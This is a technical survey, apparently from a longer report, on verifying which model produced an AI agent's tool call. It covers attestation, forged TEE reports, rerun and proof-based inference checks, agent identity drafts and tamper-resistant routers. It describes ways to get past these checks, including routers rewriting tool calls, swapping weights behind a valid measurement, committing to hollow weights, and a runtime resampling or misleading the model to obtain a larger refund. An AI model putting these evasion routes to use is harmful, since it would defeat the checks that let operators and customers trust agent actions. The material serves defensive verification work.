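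This fits the audit experiment, where the tools for inspecting the model forced the software to send instructions one at a time, which alone accounted for nearly all of the overhead. The same effect may explain part of Schambach and colleagues' result, since their overhead fell from 63% to 35% as the server handled more requests at once and spread the fixed part across them.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low overhead figures, but they compared the same machine with protection on and off. They did not measure startup or attestation time. Tuned systems probably lose only a few per cent of their performance, but an operator who turns on confidential mode without tuning the software could lose a third.

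Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, so a model that needs several GPUs has to send data through the host. The newer Blackwell GPUs add encryption for those links.

### Forged reports

Attestation is meant to remove the need to trust the operator, who usually has physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an attack, disclosed in 2025, in which researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to fully updated servers and extracted the keys used to authenticate Intel's attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any software, and that report can include a launch measurement that commits to the right weights. The researchers also presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own and ran the workload without any protection.

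*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later physical attack that requires a cheap device and one brief visit to the server. On Intel's TDX, the attack let a rogue virtual machine present a trusted one's launch measurement, which the processor signed.

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks. A bank renting machines from a large cloud company can reasonably accept that, because the company's data centres are hard to enter. It is much less reassuring if the suspect owns the hardware. An anonymous reseller with a server on its own premises could forge reports for about the price of a laptop. The evidence is probably strongest where Acme runs its service on another company's cloud, because Acme would then need that company's help to reach the machine.

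Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some services have begun to adopt. One is to verify that the machine is in a secure data centre, and the other is to accept only processors on a list of those known to be in one. Both partly replace trust in the chip with trust in whoever guards the data centre.

Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor change protected memory and forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers this attack and another that exposes protected data.

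The attestation report can also be poorly tied to the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the two together, and none prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a compromised one. The protocol is designed mainly to verify what software is running, not where the server is. A runtime could therefore check a valid report from one machine and receive its proposed refund from another.

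Even without an attack, the verifier has to trust the chip makers, because they issue the root certificates. NVIDIA also supplies the values that a GPU's report must match. Gu and colleagues found much of NVIDIA's system closed to outside inspection. In the parts they could examine, they found unencrypted control data that a hostile host could read and, in some cases, alter. They reported these problems to NVIDIA.

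### Changes after loading

dm-verity no longer checks the weights once they are in GPU memory. From then on, the customer relies on the measured software not to change them. Many inference servers can load adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and some can replace weights while running. If the approved software permits this, the server can change its model and still produce the same launch measurement.

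Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, effectively as root. The encryption keeps out the host, but it doesn't protect against someone with a session inside the machine. To address this, ENCLAVEX measures the running AI application as well as the virtual machine, and releases secrets only to an application that passes the check. For a server that only runs one model, removing remote access from the measured image would be a simpler precaution.

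An attacker who exploits a bug in the inference server could also take control after launch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the main risks and recommend keeping the measured software small. They also warn that an attacker may start an old, vulnerable version that still has a valid measurement, so verifiers have to drop a release's reference values when they retire it.

A fresh report repeats the measurement from launch, so it does not solve any of this. It proves that the machine started with the approved software and, with Modelwrap, that this software could read only the approved weights from that disk. Whether those weights produced the €40 refund depends on what the software did next. An auditor can determine this fairly well for a small, open program with one model and no remote access, but would struggle with a large, closed one.

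### Which providers offer attested inference

Attested inference is reaching the large model companies, mainly as a privacy feature. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. The service processes prompts in what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments. Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak data.

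Smaller providers have made TEEs their selling point. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, and puts such providers' share of the tokens OpenRouter processes at 0.5% or less.

A service can keep prompts private without committing to any weights. For privacy, the customer needs to know that the software won't reveal the prompt, and a generic loader can meet that requirement with any model. Tinfoil wrote in 2026 that it had not seen another inference provider guarantee a specific set of weights that clients could verify. Tinfoil has an obvious interest in saying so, but its own attestation reports can be traced to a root hash that outsiders can recompute for public models. The shop would need to find out whether another provider's measured software checks the weights against a fixed hash before treating that provider's attestation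 as evidence of the model.

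## Recomputing or proving a model's output

Someone who holds the model's weights can check the €40 refund by rerunning the prompt and seeing whether it produces the same tool call. If nobody outside Acme has the weights, Acme can construct a mathematical proof that those weights produced the reply. Both methods give evidence about one particular output, which an attestation report or a set of probes cannot do.

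Rerunning a model to check a reply is faster than generating the reply. The model generates one token at a time, but a checker who already has the full text can get the model's predictions for every position in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. In that format 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. On an inference server, the order depends on the GPU, the software and how many requests share a batch. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and other customers' requests can affect which ones.

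The errors are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the reply then continues from a different word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and gave 80 different replies.

Some software keeps the order of operations the same regardless of load, so a rerun on the same type of device with the same software matches exactly. But providers often mix GPU types and write their own code, so an outside checker normally has to tolerate small differences.

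Random sampling is easier to deal with, because a server computes its "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and a checker with the seed can reproduce them. But a provider that chose the seed could try many until the model proposed the refund the provider wanted. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, therefore assumes that the server did not choose the seed.

### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR compares tokens under a shared seed. Most modern inference servers pick a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

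z<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T·g<sub>i</sub>,

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g<sub>i</sub> is the noise that the seed determines. The checker then works as follows:

1. Run the prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model to get the scores at each position.
2. Regenerate the noise from the seed and find the token with the highest total.
3. Subtract the total of the provider's token from that highest total, and cap the result.
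4. Average the results over many tokens and compare the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

Suppose the checker's totals are 5.31 for "40", 5.30 for "45" and 1.20 for "400". A provider that returned "45" would score 0.01, which rounding could explain. A provider that returned "400" would score 4.11.

The team tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of honest providers' tokens exactly matched the checker's. The team measured detection by AUC over false-alarm rates of at most 1%, where a score of 1 means perfect separation of honest from faulty batches. Token-DiFR detected weights reduced to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect lower precision in the model's working memory of earlier text.

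Results were worse for the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from different GPUs. The standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The team also excluded one honest software package from the main results for this model, because it caused differences as large as a change they wanted to detect. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable, much as an auditor does for behavioural tests.

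These tests altered precision, temperature, seed or sampling code, but not the model itself. A different model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy, but a tool call of perhaps 30 tokens may be too short to reveal the compressed copy. Karvonen and colleagues regard a reply that matches the trusted one exactly as effectively legitimate. That seems fair for the refund, because if the full model would also have proposed €40 from the same prompt and seed, the substitution did not affect this payment. But the match does not show which copy produced the reply. An investigator who suspects somebody changed €40 to €400 should also check the scores of individual tokens, because averaging over a long reply could hide one large score.

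### TOPLOC and activation commitments

A provider can also save evidence while it generates the reply. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) in the final hidden layer, encoded compactly as a polynomial. A checker who has the weights, but not necessarily the seed, can later run the text through the model again and test whether the new activations are close enough to the stored ones.

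The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. For a model with 4,096 two-byte activations per token, storing all the activations for those 32 tokens would take 262,144 bytes, about 1,000 times as much. *TOPLOC* reports that the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false positives.

Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as reduced precision. When they instead fitted a classifier to the same stored values, they could detect 4-bit weights within relatively few tokens. Their variant, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides know and stores the much shorter result. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

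Two tokens are few enough to check a single tool call. But matching activations show only that the activations fit the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write anything, run the claimed model over it and store genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to cheat, because the provider still has to run the right model. By their throughput figures, however, a model reads a finished text three to five times as fast as it generates one, so a provider that wrote the reply with a small model could still save money. The cost of running the model also wouldn't deter an attacker inside the server who wanted a €400 refund.

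### Who can rerun the refund

In deployment B, the shop can check its own inference server. It can also check a vendor of an open-weight model, even without a seed, by sending test questions at temperature zero, as Karvonen and colleagues did with several services selling Llama 3.1 8B. However, this tests only the service. The shop can check a past refund only if somebody kept its exact context, settings and seed.

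Deployment C is harder. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has the weights, the full context (which may include the provider's hidden prompts) or the seed. Only Acme or an auditor it admits could do the rerun.

### Proving the computation

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines verifiable computing as cryptographic techniques for proving that somebody carried out a computation correctly, usually with far less work for the verifier than repeating it. A zero-knowledge (ZK) proof also hides the secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. Allen and colleagues warn that people often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge.

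The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) writes the later check as

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π) → accept or reject,

where A is the model's public architecture, x the prompt, y the reply, Com(W) the commitment to weights W, and π the proof. The verifier should accept only if some weights match the commitment and make A turn x into y.

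Checking a matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a language model's work, can take far less computation than repeating it. To check a server's claim that matrices P and Q multiply to give R, a classic method is to pick a random vector v and compare P(Qv) with Rv. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, and a wrong R almost always fails the comparison. Inference proofs extend the idea to the whole model. The prover expresses every step as equations, combines them using random numbers, and shows that the combination holds for the committed weights. Both sides derive the random numbers by hashing the prover's earlier messages, so the prover cannot pick convenient ones.

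The equations need exact whole numbers, so these systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with integers. They also compute modulo a prime number, so two values that differ by exactly that prime look equal. Sable's prime is 2<sup>31</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1, and Solberg shows that every quantity in its equations stays small enough to rule out such false matches.

### The largest models so far

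Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. FlashProve has proved inference for Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model by total size that any system here has handled. Maverick is a mixture of experts with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion. The table combines FlashProve timings from Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), Solberg's timings for Sable, and timings for zkLLM and DeepProve from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The hardware differs between systems.

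| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, 24 requests together | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 24 × 1,024 | About 221 s | 9 ms |
| FlashProve, one request | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 1,024 | About 59 s | 57 ms |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 23 ms |
| zkLLM | A 7B model | 1,024 | 33.6 s | 33 ms |
| DeepProve | A 270M model | 1,024 | 1,278 s | 1.2 s |

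The time per token makes FlashProve look somewhat better than it is. According to Solberg, its default proof processes up to 1,024 tokens but checks only one, the model's most likely next token after that text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Neither the default proof nor the optional policy checks random sampling. An agent's system prompt and tool descriptions alone could fill 1,024 tokens.

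Sable proves every token of a reply, along with the sampling and the decision to stop, for contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. But it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits open-weight models. Unlike someone rerunning the model, the verifier needs neither the weights nor a GPU. One processor core can check the 4,096-token proof, which is 134.8 MiB, in 19 seconds.

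Proving a model's output still takes much more computation than inference. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A shop could afford that for a refund, but it might be too expensive for every file a coding agent reads.

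The software must also be correct. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove the protocol sound and to write a slow reference verifier. Their faster everyday verifier gave the same result as the reference verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly.

### The integer model and the model on sale

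Converting a model to integers changes some of its answers. FlashProve's integer version preferred a different next token than the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B did so at 13.7% of positions. The loss of quality may be small, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

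A provider would still have to serve the integer version or accept that it could not prove some honest replies. Song adds that when weights are secret, even failing to produce a proof reveals something about the hidden computation.

### Proving only a sample

FlashProve-Next, Song's alternative, works with an unmodified floating-point server. The server records its work, and after it replies, a separate program proves randomly selected steps, allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − σ)<sup>k</sup>. Song assumes a cheating provider can make 2<sup>64</sup> attempts and wants its total chance of success below 2<sup>−40</sup>. For σ = 0.5, this requires k to be at least 104, and the system takes 105 samples from each of three groups.

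With that setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering σ to 0.1 means about 6.6 times as much work to prove each reply. Changing €40 to €400 might alter a single token, and Song explicitly excludes such small edits from the guarantee. The system is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve and takes 450 seconds to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B.

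Other sampled designs make different compromises. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a full run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens one path through the network, which the client checks in 12.44 milliseconds. The opened path includes some of the weights, so a company with a secret model would reveal part of it. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs by requiring the hash of one layer's output to match the hash of the next layer's input. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of layers and covers models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters.

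### Checking before the money moves

| Method | What the checker needs besides the prompt and reply | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed | Every token, with some tolerance |
| TOPLOC | Weights, stored activations | Whether the text fits the model |
| FlashProve | Commitment, proof | One token by default |
| Sable | Commitment, proof | Every token, sampling and stopping |
| FlashProve-Next | Commitment, proof | A random sample of steps |

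All five checks happen after the model has replied, so a tool server that needs the result before acting has to wait. A rerun might take seconds if the checker keeps a second copy of the model loaded. With FlashProve, one request takes about 59 seconds to prove and 17 to verify. A customer won't notice if a refund takes 76 seconds longer, but an agent that made 50 calls in sequence would spend more than an hour waiting. It would probably make more sense to hold only large or irreversible actions until they are checked, and to check a sample of the rest afterwards.

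The tool server would also need the whole prompt, because the verifier takes it as an input. For the refund, that could include the customer's messages and earlier tool results. The shop could instead have a separate service verify the proof and send the tool server a signed result, but the tool server would then have to trust that service.

An accepted proof ties the reply to a commitment, not to the name `acme-large-2026-09-14`. Acme could commit from the start to weights that take almost no computation, and its proofs would still pass. *Hollow-LLM Attack* is named after this attack. Outsiders can recompute Sable's commitment for an open model, but if the weights are hidden, Acme or an auditor who has examined them must sign a statement linking the commitment to the model's name, as with a root hash.

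## Proposals for carrying model evidence in an agent's credentials

A root hash, a rerun or a proof of inference can affect the refund only if the result reaches the tool server. The tool server currently gets a SPIFFE ID, a signature and the arguments of the call, and none of these identifies a model. Several groups have drafted ways to add information about the model. The drafts differ in who vouches for the model, which matters far more than the token format.

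### A name, a hash or a receipt

The simplest addition is a model name that the operator writes into the agent's token, such as `acme-large-2026-09-14`. A tool server could use the name to refuse agents still configured for a retired model. This is useful when everyone is honest, but the runtime can call a different model while it holds the token.

A credential issuer could go further and check a hash of the weights before signing. The credential would then be evidence of what a machine held at the time of the check, but the issuer has to check the machine that runs the model. In deployment B the weights are on the inference server, while the tool server receives only the runtime's SVID. Even a perfect check of the inference server would give the tool server no evidence about the model unless the runtime passed some on.

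A receipt is a signed record of one request and one response. If the inference server signs it, the tool server has evidence about this particular refund.

| Statement | Who vouches for it | What it covers | What can be wrong despite a valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | The agent's operator | The agent's configuration | The runtime calls another model |
| Weight hash checked before issuance | The credential issuer | The weights at the time of the check | The server loads other weights afterwards |
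| Receipt | The inference server | One request and its response | The server misreports its own weights |

### Making an SVID depend on the weights

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIFFE as attesting which node or container is running, not which model weights. SPIRE's plugins support this description, since none of its five built-in workload attestors hashes a model's weights as a separate item. The SPIRL and Teleport attestors check containers and the signatures on their images.

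Deployment A is a partial exception, because a pinned image digest covers the weights packed into the image. An operator would need a custom plugin to cover weights on a mounted volume, and some company may well have written one for its own servers.

*Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines controls on the agent runtime with optional hardware monitoring. A buyer would still have to ask whether the monitoring includes a hash of the model's weights and whether an agent that fails the monitoring loses its credential.

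Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, propose an issuing process that could include such a check:

1. The agent sends a credential request to an identity proxy, which plays much the same part as a SPIRE agent.
2. The proxy gathers evidence about the agent from the operating system and hardware.
3. A verifier, which may be the identity server itself, assesses the evidence.
4. The server decides whether to issue the credential.

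The same process applies to renewals, which would be an improvement on SPIRE, which appears to renew X.509 certificates based on one inspection. But the draft does not specify what the evidence must contain. The extended credential it defines names the agent and its owner but not the model, so a tool server would have to know the issuer's policy to conclude anything about the weights. Ni and Liu published this version as individuals in February 2026, and it was valid until 1 September.

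### The draft attestation token for AI agents

For the contents of the evidence, Ni and Liu point to a companion draft. The IETF standardised the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) in April 2025 as a signed format for reporting what a device or program consists of, but gave it no fields for AI models. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose some. For the refund agent in deployment A, the main ones might look like this in JSON:

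```
{
  "swname": "refund-agent",
  "ai_model_id": "urn:dev:shop.example:refund-model-v2",
  "ai_model_hash": {"alg": "SHA-256", "hash": "..."},
  "eat_nonce": "..."
}
```

The hash covers the model's weights and architecture. Other fields can hold a separate hash of the architecture, an identifier for the training data, the list of APIs the agent may call and a reference to its software bill of materials. An agent that uses several models lists each with its own identifier and hash.

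The token is meant to build on hardware, with the processor measuring the TEE or operating system, which then hashes the model files. The hash therefore comes from a layer below the agent. The platform's owner, the agent's operator and the model's developer can each sign their own part. But another part of the draft has the agent's runtime check the developers' signatures before it loads the models. An attacker who controlled the runtime could skip that check, so an implementer would need to decide which component hashes the files.

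The tool server could verify the token itself or rely on a lead verifier, which passes each part to a specialist verifier that holds the right keys. The verifier should compare the model hash with a trusted catalogue. If any part fails verification, the whole token fails, unless the deployment's policy allows an exception.

Some of the draft's rules are weak for this purpose. It only recommends hardware backing, and only "where available", so an ordinary program could sign the token and still conform. It recommends hashing the model file rather than the weights in memory, so the hash would miss a later reduction in precision. For a model behind a cloud API, as in deployment C, the draft says the agent should supply an identifier that the verifier can match against a statement from the provider. The agent's token adds no measurement of the provider's weights, though the provider's statement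 may be true.

A model hash in an agent's identity document can fail to show which model is running. Ramil and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier scheme in which a trusted issuer vouches for the hash. An attacker who compromises the issuer can get a swapped model approved, and nothing checks the model at runtime. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing the agent's behaviour with its recorded profile instead. They leave TEEs out of their design to keep it widely compatible, so it is subject to the error rates of behavioural tests.

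The attestation profile is an early draft. Its February 2026 version, valid until 27 August, was an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF. The draft also assigns the code −44 to SHA-384, but the registry it cites assigns that code to SHA-512, so two programmers following the draft carefully could compute different hashes for the same model.

### Signing the action, the description or the permission

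Other proposals attach signatures to agents without measuring the model, and it is easy to read more into them than they contain.

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes that each agent exchange its SVID for a short-lived token that permits one class of action. The token is bound to the measurement of a TEE, so a compromised program elsewhere on the host cannot reuse it.

The TEE contains a policy filter. The model runs on an untrusted GPU and sends the filter its raw score for each possible next token. The filter sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so the model cannot produce an action that the policy's grammar excludes. For the shop, the grammar could rule out refunds above €500 whichever model was running. It would still allow refunds of both €40 and €400, and someone could replace the weights on the GPU without changing the measurement.

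Sharma tested a formal model of the design, not a working system. A model checker explored 324 distinct states and found no forbidden action. The goal of enforcement in less than a millisecond is untested on real hardware. Because a remote attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds, the design reuses each one for a set period, which is 60 seconds in the medical example.

In the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent advertises its skills and address in a document called an Agent Card, but anyone can write a card claiming to be the payment processor. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes how Kagenti uses signed cards to address this. When an agent starts, a helper container fetches an SVID from SPIRE and signs the card with the SVID's private key. Kagenti then checks the certificate and confirms that the SPIFFE ID has the expected namespace and service account.

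If somebody changes one character of the card, verification fails. But if the card named a model, the signature would only protect that name from later edits. Red Hat acknowledges that a compromised build pipeline could also put an altered card into a genuine workload, and the card would still pass verification. It is exploring Sigstore signatures made at build time to address this. It is also still asking for advice on key rotation, which is awkward because the certificate used to sign the card may last only an hour.

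*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) comes closer to the audit record needed for the refund. The draft defines a "Permit", a signed record of the decision to allow or deny an action, made before the action. The Permit can contain the agent's SPIFFE ID and, unlike the minimum record in the main IETF agent draft, has a field for the model. A second record, written when the request goes out, stores a hash of what the agent sent.

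For the runtime's call to Acme, the model field would presumably contain `acme-large-latest`, the name the runtime asked for. The hashes cover only part of the request and none of the reply, so a Permit cannot show which model answered. They also leave out the web address, which contains the refund's order number (`/refunds?order=8812`), so somebody could redirect the €40 to another order without changing the hash of the body. Munoz suggests adding an HTTP message signature to cover the rest of the request, but the reference implementation does not yet do so.

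### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might eventually make these proposals more consistent. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a project on agent identity. The paper lists SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify and authenticate agents. Its open questions include which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should change with the task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware or software. A model hash would be one possible answer, but the paper does not propose it.

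The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a post based on the comments, NIST then described many of the problems as ones identity management has had for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

In November the project was still collecting comments but had released a summary of those received so far, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper uses "AI"). The NCCoE plans a demonstration and eventually a practice guide. Its first effort focuses on agents inside a company and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so operators of tool servers that deal with those agents will have to wait longer for guidance.

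The number of proposals keeps growing. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent proposals, both called AAuth. Both concern authorisation, which is mostly about what an agent may do, not which model it runs.

### AEGIS: a router its operator cannot read

Evidence about a reply is of little use if a router can change the reply before it reaches the agent. Researchers have seen routers rewrite tool calls, so two groups have tried to protect replies in transit without requiring changes from providers.

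*The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a router that handles prompts and replies only inside a TEE, in this case an AWS Nitro Enclave. Login, billing and the choice of account stay on the operator's ordinary server. A request goes through these steps:

1. A small program on the client's machine, the sidecar, checks the enclave's attestation report against a measurement that the client obtained by rebuilding the published source code. It sends the prompt only if everything matches.
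2. The operator's server picks an account and names a provider. The enclave looks up that provider's address in a list built into its own image.
3. The enclave passes the request body to the provider unchanged, and passes the reply back unchanged.

The researchers tried four attacks: rewriting a tool call, swapping the name of a software package, rewriting only after a trigger, and scanning the traffic for secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. In another test, the operator's server recorded a different model from the one named in the request, and the request still reached the provider as the client had written it. So an operator can't secretly request a cheaper model, although it can still choose among the approved providers.

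The trusted code is only 851 lines long, so a client could realistically check it. In a test with ten faults planted one at a time, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The test was small, and a malicious author would presumably hide a fault more carefully.

AEGIS added a median of only 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, with 2.0 milliseconds coming from the enclave and the rest from ordinary relaying. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB request. Opening an attested session took another 12 milliseconds. All 100 test requests to each of three real providers succeeded. The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted traffic, from which an observer can sometimes reconstruct text.

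The sidecar gets good evidence but can't pass it on, because the protection comes from a live TLS session, which leaves no signature over the reply. The shop's tool server would therefore have to trust the runtime's report of what arrived. The researchers suggest adding signed receipts for anyone who wants to check later.

### TrustedARI: a shared TLS session

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrustedARI*, avoid special hardware. They use secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing them to each other. The agent and the router act together as a single TLS client:

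- During the handshake, the agent checks the provider's certificate itself, so the router cannot substitute another provider.
- Each side holds half of the key that encrypts requests. They build each request jointly, with the agent's prompt and the router's API key, and neither sees the other's part.
- Only the agent gets the whole key that decrypts replies.
- The router still has to charge for usage, so the agent sends it the token count with a zero-knowledge proof that the number came from the encrypted reply.

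The costs are much higher than those of AEGIS:

| Step | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Connection setup, once per provider | About 7 s on the fastest test network, 36 s on the slowest | 134 MB |
| Building and encrypting one request | 1.32 s of computation | 42.65 MB |
| Proving the usage figures for one reply | 3.5 s, which can wait until later | Not reported here |

The paper's headline figure of 0.19 seconds per request covers only hiding the field lengths, not the encryption, which takes most of the time. The test requests averaged only 543 bytes, while a coding agent may send 50,000 bytes or more of context. If traffic grew in proportion to request size, one such request would generate nearly 4 GB. TrustedARI may suit short calls to web services, but it looks impractical for most agents' calls to a model.

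Li and colleagues also assume that both sides follow the protocol, though either may be greedy or curious. They argue that if a router broke the protocol while building a request, it would mostly cause the request to fail. The handshake and billing steps have stronger protection.

TrustedARI does leave a kind of evidence. The agent commits to its half of the reply key before it receives the router's half, and can later prove facts about a reply's contents. In principle, it could prove the refund amount as well as the token count. The router can accept such a proof because it carried the encrypted reply itself. A tool server would have to trust the router's copy, because it did not carry the reply and an agent with both halves of the key could encrypt a fake one.

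Neither design shows which weights the provider ran. Both rely on the provider being honest and protect the data sent between its server and the agent. Some providers return a model name with each reply, and that name would be more useful under either design because a router could no longer rewrite it.

### Do providers sign their responses?

If a provider signed each reply, the agent would have evidence to pass on, and the reply could travel through any router. When Liu and colleagues studied malicious routers in spring 2026, they found no major provider that signed its tool calls. *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, which cites that study, still treats provider signatures as opt-in for each provider. A large provider may have started signing since then, but an operator should not count on it.

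Some intermediaries sign the responses they handle. For example, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes an open-source gateway from OpenGradient that runs in an enclave and signs hashes of responses. The gateway also converts requests and replies between formats, so its signature shows what the gateway's code produced, which may differ from the text the provider returned.

### A complete chain for the refund

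The following chain is an analysis that combines parts of separate proposals. It is not a tested system. Suppose Acme serves its model from a TEE, and the root hash of the weights starts with `8e21`. A tool server that wanted to trace the €40 refund to those weights would need six links:

| Link | What it contributes | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured weight hash | The server's launch measurement covers `8e21` and the code that blocks other weights | An approved server could load any model |
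| Developer's signature | Acme states that `8e21` is `acme-large-2026-09-14` | The weights stay the same from day to day, but nobody can say which version they are |
| Attested server key | The attestation report contains the public half of the key that signs receipts | A different machine could sign the receipts |
| Receipt | The server signs a hash of the request, the proposed tool call, the time and a nonce | Nothing connects the server to this refund |
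| Runtime signature | The runtime signs the refund request and the attached receipt with the key behind its SVID | A thief could attach the receipt to another request |
| Comparison of arguments | The tool server checks that the order, amount and currency match the proposal | A receipt for €40 could accompany a request for €400 |

The tool server, or a verifier it trusts, can do most of this work once for each server key by checking the attestation report and Acme's statement. After that, each refund needs two signature checks and a comparison. The comparison requires the text of the proposed call, so the server should sign the call separately from the rest of the reply. Otherwise the runtime would have to show the tool server everything the model wrote about the customer.

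The receipt would resolve the retry case, in which Acme moved its alias at 14:00 and the refund went through at 14:03. It would be dated 13:58 and be traceable to the weights in use then. To prevent replay, the tool server's machines would also have to share a record of the receipts they had already accepted for refunds.

In deployment B, the shop could build the whole chain itself, using its own signature instead of Acme's if it trained the model. In deployment C, the first four links depend on Acme. A router would not weaken the chain, because it could not alter the receipt without breaking the signature. AEGIS would then mainly protect the customer's privacy. An attacker who extracted the attestation key from a processor could forge both the measurement and the server key, and every later check would pass. A proof of inference could replace those two links if the model is small enough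 or the refund large enough to justify the cost, but the developer's signature and the comparison would still be needed.

Refunds that no model proposed need their own policy. A refund triggered by the shop's late-parcel rule would arrive without a receipt, so the tool server could distinguish it from a model's proposal and either reject it or accept it up to a lower limit.

A dishonest runtime could still get around the chain without breaking any link. It could send the same prompt 50 times and submit the one reply that proposed €400, or tell the model that the customer was owed €400. In either case, the receipt would be genuine. Its hash commits the runtime to the context it sent, so an investigator who obtained that context could find the false claim afterwards, but the tool server has only the hash when it decides whether to pay.
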